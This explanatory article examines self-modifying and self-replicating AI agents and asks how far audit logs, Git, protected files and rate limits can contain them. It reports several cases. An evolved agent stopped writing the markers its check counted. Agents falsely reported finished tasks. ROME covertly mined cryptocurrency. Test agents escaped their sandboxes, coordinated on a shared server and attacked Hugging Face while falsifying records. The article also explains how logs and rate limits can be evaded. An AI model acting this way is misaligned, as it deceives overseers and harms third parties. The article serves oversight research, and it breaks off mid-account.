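# Self-modifying and self-replicating AI agents: what audit logs, version control, protected files and rate limits can contain

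## Agents that rewrite and copy themselves

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model's output can start programs, change files or spend money, and the software adds the results to the model's next input. Some agents can edit the program that runs them, install new tools, start other agents and, if someone has given them a means of payment, pay for the computers that they and the new agents run on. An agent is self-modifying if the changes it makes to itself last, and self-replicating if it can set up another agent that keeps running without it.

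Developers who release such agents commonly offer four safeguards. An audit log records the agent's actions in order so that people can inspect them later. Git, the version-control system most programmers use, saves successive states of the agent's files so that people can compare or restore them. Protected files are ones the agent's tools should block it from changing. Rate limits cap how many actions of one kind the agent can take in a given period. How much each safeguard helps depends on what the agent can change about itself and how many copies of it are running.

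### The model and the software around it

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It consists of weights, which are numbers fixed during training, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), a model becomes an agent only when surrounding software supplies at least memory, to carry information between calls, and tools, to act on its environment. Engineers call this software the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's coding product, in which Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness.

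Suppose the task is to fix a program that fails one of its tests. The harness sends the model the task, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns text that requests a command, such as one that runs the tests. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the run reaches a limit on steps or cost.

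*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding harnesses and finds that each has to decide how to handle the same seven matters: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety and permissions, the coordination of several agents, and extensions. Their safety controls vary widely. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest of the eleven, has roughly 100 lines of code, and its safety controls consist of limits on cost and steps. OpenAI's Codex combines written policy rules, a language model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts what the program can reach.

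Permissions are usually part of the harness. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives typical examples, such as which shell commands need a person's approval and which directories the agent may write to. This becomes a problem when an agent can edit its own harness, because it may be able to edit the code that decides whether an action is allowed. That code, or a machine that does the same job, is called the enforcement point.

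An instance is one running agent with its own conversation, files and credentials. A provider can use the same weights to run thousands of instances at once, each with different instructions and permissions. A sub-agent is an instance that an agent starts, under the same account or on the same host, to do part of the agent's work. An instance that an agent sets up to run independently is a copy, even if its instructions differ from its parent's. A lineage is an instance and all its descendants.

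Copying an agent in this sense does not require copying the model. The copy needs the harness, some starting state and a way to pay for calls to the model, which stays where it was. Copying the weights to other hardware is harder, though Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments suggesting that small models may be months away from doing this on cheap consumer devices.

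### What can change while an agent runs

A 2025 survey offers a compact notation for the changeable parts. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write an agent system as

Π = (Γ, {ψᵢ}, {Cᵢ}, {Wᵢ})

Here Γ is the architecture, the order in which the parts of the system run and pass work to each other. Each part i has a model ψᵢ, a context Cᵢ made up of its prompt and its memory, and a set of tools Wᵢ. A strategy for self-evolution is then a function

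f(Π, τ, r) = Π′

which takes the present system, the record τ of what it observed and did, and some feedback r (a score, a test result, a written criticism), and yields a changed system. Anything inside the brackets may differ afterwards. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) divides the field in nearly the same way, into changes of model, memory, tools and workflow.

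An agent that rents its model from a provider can switch to another model, but it cannot alter the weights of the one it uses. It can, however, change everything in the harness. It can rewrite the code, including the main loop, and the prompts, which are the standing instructions the harness gives the model at every call. It can add or replace tools and add to its memory, which is often just a set of text files. It can also change the schedule, which has no letter of its own in the notation but deserves attention because a task the agent has put on a timer can run while the main loop is idle and nobody is watching.

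Self-modification here means a lasting change that an agent makes to its own code, prompts, tools, memory or schedule. Gao and colleagues require the effect to persist and to alter how the agent acts, which excludes merely following an instruction of the moment. An agent that replies in French for the rest of a conversation because a user asked it to has not modified itself, but it has if it writes "always reply in French" into a file that the harness loads at every start. A safeguard that watches only source files would miss that change.

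These softer parts also affect what an agent can do. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a program automatically improved a harness that began as little more than a command line. When the experimenters tested the parts separately, tools, long-term memory and the code between model and tools accounted for the improvement, while the system prompt alone did not. The experiment shows that an agent can change considerably while its weights stay the same, but one experiment on coding tasks is too little evidence to conclude that editing prompts is harmless.

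Gao and colleagues also describe self-evolution with no human intervention as an aspiration and not yet the norm. Others have described the systems they built less cautiously.

### The Automaton

On 17 February 2026, according to CryptoRank, the developer Sigil Wen announced on X that he had built the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". His project, Conway Research, published the program as open source under the name Automaton. It is a useful running example because it both modifies and copies itself, and its builders promise all four of the safeguards above in a few lines.

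The phrase "the first AI" needs some qualification. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, describes the Automaton as a harness. The models inside it come from other companies, and the README of Conway Research's *Automaton* lists Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2.5. Wen added the software that lets such a model hold money, rent machines and alter its own surroundings.

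The design follows the loop already described, with the steps named think, act, observe and repeat. When it first starts, the program creates a cryptocurrency wallet, obtains a key to Conway's services and begins to carry out a "genesis prompt", the initial instruction from its human creator. At each turn the model receives the agent's identity, credit balance and history, reasons about what to do, calls tools and receives the results. It has tools to run commands on a Linux machine, read and write files, register internet domains and make payments. A background program called the heartbeat runs scheduled tasks between turns, even while the main loop sleeps. An agent stops when its money runs out. If it does well, it may fund and start a "child", which has its own wallet and identity and counts as a copy in the terms used here.

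Conway Research states that the agent can, while running, edit its source code, install tools, change the heartbeat schedule and create skills (packaged instructions for some kind of task). The agent also writes a description of itself in a file named SOUL.md and revises it over time. The harness probably loads this file as part of the "identity" that the model receives at each turn, in which case the agent also writes part of its own prompt.

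Against all this the README sets the following assurances:

- an audit log records every modification;
- Git keeps versions of every modification, in a folder called .automaton in the agent's home directory;
- the agent cannot modify protected files, which Conway Research identifies as "the constitution, core laws";
- rate limits prevent runaway self-modification;
- the human creator has full rights to audit every change.

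The constitution has three laws, in order of priority: the agent must never harm people, must support itself through honest work, and must never deceive, though it owes nothing to strangers. Every child agent receives the same constitution.

The wording above comes from the README of a fork, a separate copy of the repository that another GitHub user keeps, and it may not match later releases of the project. SourcePulse's *automaton*, an entry in an index of open-source software, summarises the original repository about three months after its creation. It repeats the claims about logging, Git versions and unchangeable core files but does not mention rate limits. Only the fork's README mentions those, and it gives no figure for them and does not explain which part of the program applies them or who can raise them. Both texts are based on the builders' own description rather than on tests.

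It is also unclear how widely people use the software. Wen claimed in the February interview that thousands of automatons were contacting GitHub for updates and deciding for themselves whether to upgrade. No independent count supports this. SourcePulse lists 4,524 stars, which measure interest among GitHub users, not the number of running agents. At the time of that listing, the code had last been changed a month earlier. Wen warns in the README that some things may break at this early stage.

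### What a safeguard might be guarding against

"Runaway self-modification" is a vague phrase, and an agent that changes itself can go wrong in ways that call for quite different remedies.

The simplest case is an honest mistake, where the agent is doing what its operator asked but makes an edit that breaks something. The documentation for Evolver, a program for agents that change their own code, describes where such mistakes do the most damage. An error in the code that validates changes can let dangerous changes through, and an error in the code that restores earlier versions can make the restoration fail and lose data. One bad edit can therefore disable the safeguard that should have caught the next. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that attempts at self-improvement can damage behaviour that previously worked, and lists reliable self-modification among the open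 problems. Still, honest mistakes are the easiest case for a safeguard, because nothing in the agent's behaviour works against the log or the backup, and an operator who looks will probably find the fault.

Gradual drift is harder to catch, because each change may look reasonable. Qu and colleagues describe two ways it could arise. First, agents build on their own earlier outputs, so a small early inaccuracy can spread through later steps. Second, an agent that adjusts its methods according to revenue may move towards spam or fraud if those pay better than honest work, even though nobody designed it to. The argument for this second mechanism is based on incentives. They cite cases in which people used language models for spam and phishing, which shows that such uses can be profitable, but they do not present an agent that drifted in this way. If one did, a reviewer who compared today's files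 with yesterday's might notice nothing wrong, while a comparison with files from three months ago would reveal more. A rate limit would slow the drift without changing its direction.

Agents that act against their instructions may also work around the safeguard itself. An agent could do this without malice or an inner life, if getting past the safeguard is one way to reach its goal. Qu and colleagues largely set this possibility aside, because their analysis assumes that language models go on following instructions. Events in 2026 cast some doubt on that assumption. Tom's Guide's *I’m not trying to convince you of anything* mentions in passing that OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment for cybersecurity tests through a previously undiscovered vulnerability and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because this was a test of hacking, it is weak evidence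 of how an agent that writes blog posts would behave. But it does show a failure of isolation, which is a stronger safeguard than most on the Automaton's list.

In practice, the same event can fit all of these descriptions. Suppose an agent deletes its old log entries. The missing log looks much the same whether the agent chose the wrong folder when the disk was full, a long series of tidying-up changes had shortened the period for which it keeps records a little each week, or the entries recorded something that would have led the operator to stop it.

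### Two questions to put to any safeguard

The layout of the Automaton's code gives some reason for concern that the agent can change the enforcement point. According to the README, the audit log is in a folder named self-mod, the Git functions are in one named git, and the tracking of descendants is in one named replication. All three are inside the program's source directory, which the agent can edit. The README's examples of protected files are the constitution and the core laws, not the logging code. A fuller list in the program may well cover these folders, but Conway Research's wording doesn't settle whether it does. Even if nobody can alter the file of laws, separate code has to enforce them. By contrast, when a cloud provider refuses to run a machine because the account is empty, that decision happens on the provider's computers, so the agent can't affect it by rewriting its own harness.

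A limit on one agent may not hold once the agent has copied itself. Qu and colleagues observe that replication makes persistence a property of a lineage rather than of an instance, since operators can shut down one member while the rest keep running. Limits may change in a similar way. Suppose, for illustration, that each instance is capped at ten self-modifications an hour. An agent and its three children can then make forty changes an hour between them without any of them exceeding the cap. Audit logs have a similar problem. Each child runs in a new sandbox, so if it stores its records as its parent does, they sit in its own home directory, on a machine that the human creator of the first agent may not know about.

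The answers also depend on each other. An operator might lock the parent's logging code and rate limits so that the parent cannot change them. But if the parent can choose the code its child runs, it can start a child without logging or rate limits.

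## How an agent modifies itself and what goes wrong

An agent that can run commands and write to the files that contain its own code and prompts can modify itself with the same tools it uses for other work. Self-modifying systems differ mainly in how they decide whether to keep a change, and many of their failures come from that decision.

### One change, step by step

*Self-Adapting AI Agents on OpenClaw*, a web page by Bau Lab at Northeastern University, gives a simple example. OpenClaw is an open-source harness that connects a language model of the user's choice to messaging apps, tools, a memory and a schedule. After a virtual machine restarted, the libraries that the lab's agents needed for web browsing were missing. The agents identified the missing libraries, installed them, and wrote a startup script so that the problem wouldn't come back.

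A change like this begins when a command returns an error message and the model responds with a diagnosis and a proposed fix. An agent can't react to a failure that leaves no trace in its input. The fix takes effect only when the harness runs the command or writes the file. Installing the libraries was an ordinary repair that another restart might have undone, but adding the startup script was a self-modification because the script affects every later start.

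When an edit takes effect depends on what the agent edited. A running program usually keeps using the code it loaded at the start, so changes to its source code do nothing until it restarts. If the harness reads a prompt file at every turn, a change to that file takes effect on the next turn. Gödel Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys, avoids the restart by "monkey patching", or replacing parts of a program in memory while it runs.

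The last step is to judge whether the change worked. Either a test decides this, or the agent does by producing a message that says so. The agent's own verdict is easy to get and always available, but it can be wrong. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 during which twenty researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents fail. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent was asked by someone other than its owner to delete a sensitive email, but had no tool for doing so. With that person's approval, it reset its whole email account instead. It lost access to its mail and did not properly check that the message was gone.

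These cases show that false reports of success happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues were looking for single counterexamples, and they had given the agents unrestricted access to the command line, against OpenClaw's security recommendations. Their study also gives reason to doubt how independent the agents were. The lab's web page says "Nobody told them how" to set up email, but the study reports that this took a great deal of human help. It also reports that the agents rarely used their scheduled turns to pursue goals on their own, and usually asked a person for instructions.

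### Prompt files that work like code

A handful of text files contain much of what distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. AGENTS.md contains the agent's operating instructions, SOUL.md its personality and values, TOOLS.md its notes on tools, and USER.md what it knows about its owner. MEMORY.md holds facts and decisions the agent should keep between sessions. According to Shapira and colleagues, the harness inserts the main configuration files into the model's input on every turn, and the agent can edit all of them, including its operating instructions.

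Editing these files changes an agent's behaviour because the model has nowhere else to get the rules. Its weights are the same for every customer of the provider, so if one agent asks before it sends an email and another doesn't, the whole difference may be a line in AGENTS.md. A few lines of code that block the email until someone approves it could do the same job more reliably, since a model sometimes ignores an instruction. But deleting the instruction removes the approval step, just as deleting the code would.

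Mistakes in prompt edits are also harder to notice than mistakes in code. A typo in source code often stops the program from starting, which alerts the operator. Bau Lab points out that OpenClaw's files need no compiling or deployment. A badly worded sentence therefore loads without an error, and the first sign of trouble may be something the agent does a week later.

OpenClaw encourages agents to make such edits. Its *SOUL.md template*, the starter version of the file, contains the sentence "This file is yours to evolve." The template also includes a request that the agent tell the user whenever it changes the file. But because that request is in the same file, an agent rewriting SOUL.md can delete it as part of the rewrite it was supposed to report.

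OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* offers a prompt that users can paste in to make their agent less bland. The prompt includes an instruction to delete every rule that "sounds corporate", meaning any rule that could appear in an employee handbook. The starter file's rule against leaking private information into public spaces could meet that test, since many employee handbooks contain a similar one. The guide does advise users to put operating rules in AGENTS.md and to keep versions of SOUL.md, and there is no report of an agent deleting its privacy rule because of this prompt. Still, the model decides which rules count as corporate, and a user who wanted a livelier assistant may never check what it removed.

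One file can also control whether the agent reads another. OpenClaw agents keep daily logs, and Shapira and colleagues concluded from the documentation that the harness probably doesn't load these logs automatically. Instead, the default AGENTS.md contains an instruction to read them. If that is right, an agent that deletes this instruction while shortening AGENTS.md could lose its recent memory, even though the logs are unchanged.

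The edit can also come from an attacker. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of agent designs with OpenClaw as its case study, describes how an attacker could insert text into SOUL.md or MEMORY.md through a malicious skill or through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent reads. The harness then loads that text at each start, so the agent keeps behaving differently long after the original message is gone.

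### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A test outside the agent should be more reliable than the agent's own report. The strictest version of this idea is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) summarises it, the machine may rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected utility, the average value of the outcomes it can expect. Nobody has found a practical way to do this for a real AI system. For example, whether an extra testing tool helps a coding agent depends on the task and on how the agent's model was trained, and it is hard to prove anything about either.

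Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system starts with one simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following cycle:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few children have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
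2. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark run and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding problems, starting with ten. It adds the agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

A new agent doesn't have to beat its parent to get into the archive. In the main experiment, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder, and the final results were worse. Results were also worse when the original agent made all the edits instead of letting improved agents make them.

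After 80 new agents, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The weights never changed, and all the gains came from additions to the harness, such as an editor that could replace part of a file and a step that made several attempts and chose the best. The improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that the system had not used during the search. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

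These figures date from 2025, and companies have since replaced the models several times. Zhang and colleagues note that newer models need less elaborate harnesses on such benchmarks, so the same search might gain less today. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The lasting result is that an agent could improve its own harness over many steps with no person approving each change.

### A perfect score without a solution

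In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the system's goal to producing agents that no longer made up tool calls. With very long inputs, the model had sometimes written out an imaginary call and its result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything.

To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the harness write special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran, then searched the model's own text for those markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a call. An agent earned one point for having no imitated calls and, only if it earned that point, a second for really using tools every time the harness called the model. The agents could not see the checking code, and the researchers instructed them not to change the markers.

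Two agents stood out over 150 iterations. Node 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging, and it removed tool calls from the model's text when they had not happened. Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had stopped writing the markers the check looked for, so the model could still invent tool results undetected.

The edit looks like routine tidying. It replaces the markers with a neater record of each tool call, under the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". A reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for could easily have approved it, and anyone choosing between the two agents by score would have picked the wrong one.

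Zhang and colleagues call this "objective hacking" and report that it happened more often when the agents could see the checking code. Hiding the code helped but wasn't enough, because the check still depended on markers that the agents' own code produced. The researchers describe only this one case in detail, and they found no sign of malicious behaviour in any of the agents. Objective hacking didn't require malice, because the search kept whatever scored well, including code that removed the markers.

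### What the successors made editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the code that turned each agent's test results into an instruction about what to improve. This fixed code worked for programming because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing its own code, which is probably not true of an agent that gets better at poetry.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the part that does the task and the part that proposes improvements into a single program that the agent can edit. On Polyglot, the gains were about as large as those of the original Darwin Gödel Machine. On predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, the new system's median score on unseen examples rose from 0 to 0.71, while the original stayed at 0. The starting score of 0 is partly misleading, because the first agent failed to give answers in the required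 format. When the researchers adapted the older system to the task by hand, it reached 0.59, which was not a statistically significant difference from 0.71.

The evidence is stronger that the agents had become better at making improvements. The researchers gave agents from earlier runs the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The median gain after 50 iterations was 0.62 when they transferred only the part that proposes improvements, compared with 0.10 when they transferred only the part that does the task, although results varied widely between the five runs.

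Some agents also built themselves a memory and a tool for tracking their scores. In one run, the agent noted that a change to the paper-review prompt had gone too far, because accuracy had fallen from 61% to 52% and it was now accepting 94% of papers. The next change corrected the prompt. The agent could find this mistake because the benchmark measured accuracy, and it would not have noted a decline in something the benchmark left out.

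In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues still did not let the agents edit the tests or the rule for selecting parents, citing stability and safety. But they call making these parts editable a promising next step, and report early results on the selection rule. They also acknowledge that hiding the final test problems doesn't prevent an agent from gaming the scores it receives during the search.

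Other successors changed other parts of the design. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants. Live-SWE-Agent changes its harness, mainly its tools, while working on a problem, which probably leaves less opportunity to test a change before the agent relies on it.

### Measured losses of safety

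The coding benchmarks in these experiments measured ability, so they could not show whether the agents had become less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines whether self-improvement makes agents less safe. It defines "misevolution" as self-improvement that goes off course and leads to undesirable or harmful results, and tests four possible routes to it: changes to the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow (the order of steps an agent follows).

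| Route | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe answers on several benchmarks, after the model trained on data it had generated | varies | lower for every model |
| Memory | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | Harmful coding requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Tools the agent made | Unsafe reuse, average of eight models | no baseline | 65.5% |
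| Tools from the internet | Malicious projects refused, six models | no baseline | 0.27% to 7.28% |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% |

In tests of systems that change their own models by inventing exercises and training on them, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, even when the training data contained nothing harmful. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer by practising tasks it had failed, stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. This kind of self-modification matters less for a system like the Automaton, which rents its models.

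The memory result is more relevant to such agents. A coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and wrote down the strategies it had learned. With those notes in its input, it refused far fewer requests for harmful code than an agent with no notes. Because the comparison agent had no notes at all, part of the drop may come from the amount of extra coding text in the input rather than from what the notes recommend, but the effect for an operator is much the same. When the researchers added an instruction to treat the notes as reference material only, refusals rose to 66.9%, still well below the starting level.

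Shao and colleagues also tested what agents learn from customer feedback, using 40 cases in which the agent's memory linked a shortcut, such as offering a refund, to good ratings. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the shortcut against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the memories, this test shows how agents use a misleading record, not how often they would build one. A simulated customer-service agent did build one. It behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. The exact timing is unreliable because each check used only ten test questions, but the result shows that drift can also be sudden.

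Each tool test gave the agent two tasks in a row. The agent might first build a tool to unpack an archive file, then have to unpack an archive containing a path designed to overwrite a system file. A tool that was adequate for the first task was dangerous in the second. These experiments have no baseline, so they measure how often agents handle tools unsafely, not a loss of safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results and also had the lowest rate of unsafe behaviour among the models tested, which is a reason to treat the ranking with caution.

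In the second tool experiment, the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and offered these to agents as new tools. Almost all the agents accepted nearly every project. Here, explicitly telling agents to check for safety first raised the best model's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0%, but it still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects.

The workflow result is the hardest to foresee from reading the change. An automatic search improved an agent's workflow for programming problems over 20 rounds. The winning version generated three answers and chose the best, a common and sensible technique. But the selection step tended to select more detailed answers, which were often more harmful when the request was for malicious software. In one case, it chose code that actually communicated with an attacker's server instead of a harmless simulation.

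### How harmless edits add up

These agents became less safe without having that as a goal, because their changes were selected for something else and nothing in the selection protected safety. An invented example shows how this can happen even if every edit passes its test and is made for a good reason.

Suppose a shop's support agent changes delivery addresses when customers ask by email. Its instructions require it to check that the request comes from the email address on file and includes the order number and postcode. The agent may edit these instructions. It tests each edit on stored emails from real customers, and the score is the share of those customers it serves. None of the stored emails come from impostors.

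Suppose also that real customers pass the three checks 95%, 90% and 98% of the time, that impostors pass them 10%, 20% and 50% of the time, and that the checks are independent. The original agent then serves 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 84%, of real customers, and 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50, or 1%, of impostors. Now the agent makes three edits:

1. It drops the postcode, because the order number already identifies the customer.
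2. It accepts the date of the order from customers who have lost the order number. On this check, 97% of real customers and 50% of impostors now pass.
3. It accepts an unfamiliar email address if the customer explains that the old one no longer works. On this check, 99% of real customers and 60% of impostors now pass.

| Version | Real customers served (tested) | Impostors served (not tested) |
|---|---|---|
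| Original | 84% | 1% |
| After edit 1 | 86% | 2% |
| After edit 2 | 92% | 5% |
| After edit 3 | 96% | 30% |

Each edit raises both the tested score and the number of successful frauds. Each can also look harmless to a careful reviewer, because it leaves at least one other check untouched. If the agent had made only one of the three edits to the original instructions, impostors would have succeeded at most 6% of the time. But each edit relied on protection that another edit weakened, and because the probabilities multiply, the three edits together do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

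Every security check turns away a few real customers, so caution can only lower the score on this test. An agent that repeatedly tries edits and keeps those that raise its score will therefore tend to keep edits that make it less cautious, whatever reasons it gives for them.

If the shop added impostors' emails to the test, it would see the decline, and a gate outside the agent could refuse the third edit. This works only if someone thinks of impostors beforehand. The test, and any of the agent's own code that it depends on, must also be out of the agent's reach. The check on node 114 failed because it depended on code the agent could reach.

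## Audit logs

An audit log can fail for the same reason as the check on node 114. If the agent's own code writes the log, the agent can change the log's contents by editing that code. Judging by the layout of its code, the Automaton may be able to do this. To find out what such an agent did, people would have to rely mainly on traces its actions left elsewhere.

### What goes into a log and who writes it

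Most entries in an agent's log are tool calls, each recording the command or request the model produced, the time, and the result. A log may also contain file changes, and payments with their amounts and recipients. Many harnesses also save the model's chain of thought, the text it produces before it acts, which often includes reasons for its next step. Investigators find this text useful, but it is weaker evidence than the rest of the log. For example, an entry from a payment service shows that money moved, but the model's stated reason for the payment may not describe what led to it.

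One action can leave several records. Suppose an agent rents a server for $20 and starts a copy of itself there. The agent may write "rented a server for backups" in its notes. The harness, which carried out the tool call, may save the exact request and the reply. The hosting company records that the account started a machine, the payment service records the $20 payment, and the network operator records a connection between two addresses.

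The agent's note is the least reliable of these, because the model chose the words. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not finished. The harness's record is more reliable, because ordinary code writes it regardless of how the model describes the action. It is also usually the most detailed, but it can be trusted only as long as the agent can't change the harness. Once it can, only the records of outside systems, such as the hosting company's or the network's, stay independent, because those systems run on machines the agent doesn't control.

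Outside records contain much less. If the connection is encrypted, the network operator can see the addresses, the times and the amount of data, but not the content. The hosting company knows that a machine started, but probably not that it is running a copy of an agent. None of these records includes the agent's reasons. Their independence from the agent depends more on passwords and permissions than on where the machines are. An agent that obtains an administrator's credentials for the hosting account may be able to switch off logging there or delete old entries.

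### ROME and the firewall

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, a model meant to work as an agent that writes code and runs commands. Early one morning during training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The alerts covered attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. Nobody had asked the model to do these things, and the researchers learned of them from these outside records.

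The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured server or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside address and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, although its tasks required neither.

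The team needed both the firewall and the training records to trace the mining to the agent. The firewall could not identify the agent as the source of the traffic. The training records contained the agent's commands, but nobody had searched them for this kind of behaviour until the firewall alert. The account is a short passage in a long report about training methods and doesn't include the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check how long the mining went on or how much computing it used. Mining traffic is also fairly easy to recognise, and an agent that sent data to an ordinary website might not have set off an alert.

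### Hash chains

An operator who can't prevent changes to a log can at least make them detectable. The usual method relies on a hash function, H, which turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output. With a good cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same output. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

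h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

The chain begins with a fixed value h(0). Each later hash depends on its own entry and the previous hash, so the third hash depends on all of the first three entries. Git links its saved states in a similar way.

A toy hash function makes it possible to follow this by hand. Let each entry be a payment in dollars, and let H multiply the previous hash by 7, add the amount and keep the last three digits. The starting value is 1. An agent makes three payments and later changes the second entry from $500 to $5:

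| Entry | Original amount | Original hash | Altered amount | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 27 | $20 | 27 |
| 2 | $500 | 689 | $5 | 194 |
| 3 | $15 | 838 | $15 | 373 |

If the agent changes the amount but not the stored hashes, the change is easy to find, because recomputing the second hash gives 194 while the log contains 689. But a program that can change the entry can usually change the hashes too. Once the agent has replaced 689 with 194 and 838 with 373, the log is consistent again, and checking the log by itself won't reveal the change.

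Suppose the operator had copied the third hash, 838, to another machine before the agent altered the log. Recomputing the chain gives 373 instead, so the log must have changed. A copy of the second hash would also reveal the change, but a copy of the first wouldn't, because the first hash is 27 in both versions. To detect an altered entry, the operator needs a hash computed from that entry or a later one, saved before the alteration in a place the agent can't reach.

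The saved hash doesn't reveal the missing $500, only that at least one of the first three entries is different. An operator who had also saved the first hash could narrow this down to the second and third. To recover the original amount, the operator needs a copy of the entry itself. For a small agent, it is often simpler to copy the whole log elsewhere. Hashes are useful when the log is large or confidential, because an outside party can hold a hash without seeing the entries.

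With the toy function, the agent could hide its edit by also changing the third payment from $15 to $480, because the last hash would again be 838 and match the saved copy. A real hash function must not allow this, and nobody knows how to find such a compensating change for SHA-256.

If an operator saves a hash once a day, an agent could rewrite or remove everything logged since the last saved hash, up to a day's entries.

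In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey describe a way to protect log entries that a machine recorded before an attacker took it over. The machine has only occasional contact with a trusted computer, and the two share a secret key at the start. The machine uses the key to authenticate an entry, then replaces the key with a hash of it and deletes the old key. An attacker who takes over later finds only the current key and can't work backwards from it, so the trusted computer will notice any forgery of earlier entries. The method doesn't help if an agent can read the logging program's keys from its first run, because no entries predate its access.

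In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach assumed that the logging machine might falsify its log from the start. Auditors keep the hashes it has issued and ask it to prove that its present log still contains everything those hashes covered. If the hashes form a simple chain, the proof may have to include a value for every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach arranged them in a tree instead, so a proof needs only about one hash per level. A log of 80 million events has about 27 levels, and their proof that it contained a particular event took up 3 kilobytes, compared with perhaps 800 megabytes for a chain. Such small proofs make frequent checks practical, but someone still has to keep the earlier hashes and ask for the proofs.

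Neither design helps with an event that was never logged. If the agent in the example had made a fourth payment through a tool that the harness didn't log, the three recorded entries would still produce 838. Node 114 stopped writing the markers that the researchers were counting, and a hash chain over its log would still have passed every check. A chain also can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. If an agent writes that all tests passed when it ran none, the hash shows only that nobody has changed the entry since.

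Regular entries can help an operator notice some gaps in a log. If a harness must write an entry every minute, an hour without entries stands out, but one unrecorded payment does not. To find that payment, the operator has to compare the log with a separate record, such as the payment service's.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, investigators had to reconstruct the actions of hundreds of agents from records that some of those agents had tried to falsify. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in its own sandbox. Many had tasks that were probably impossible to solve in the permitted way. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

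Agents looking for other ways to pass found they could leave messages for each other on Artifactory, an internal server from which they downloaded software packages. Some then reached the internet from there and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records at its offices for six days in total. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

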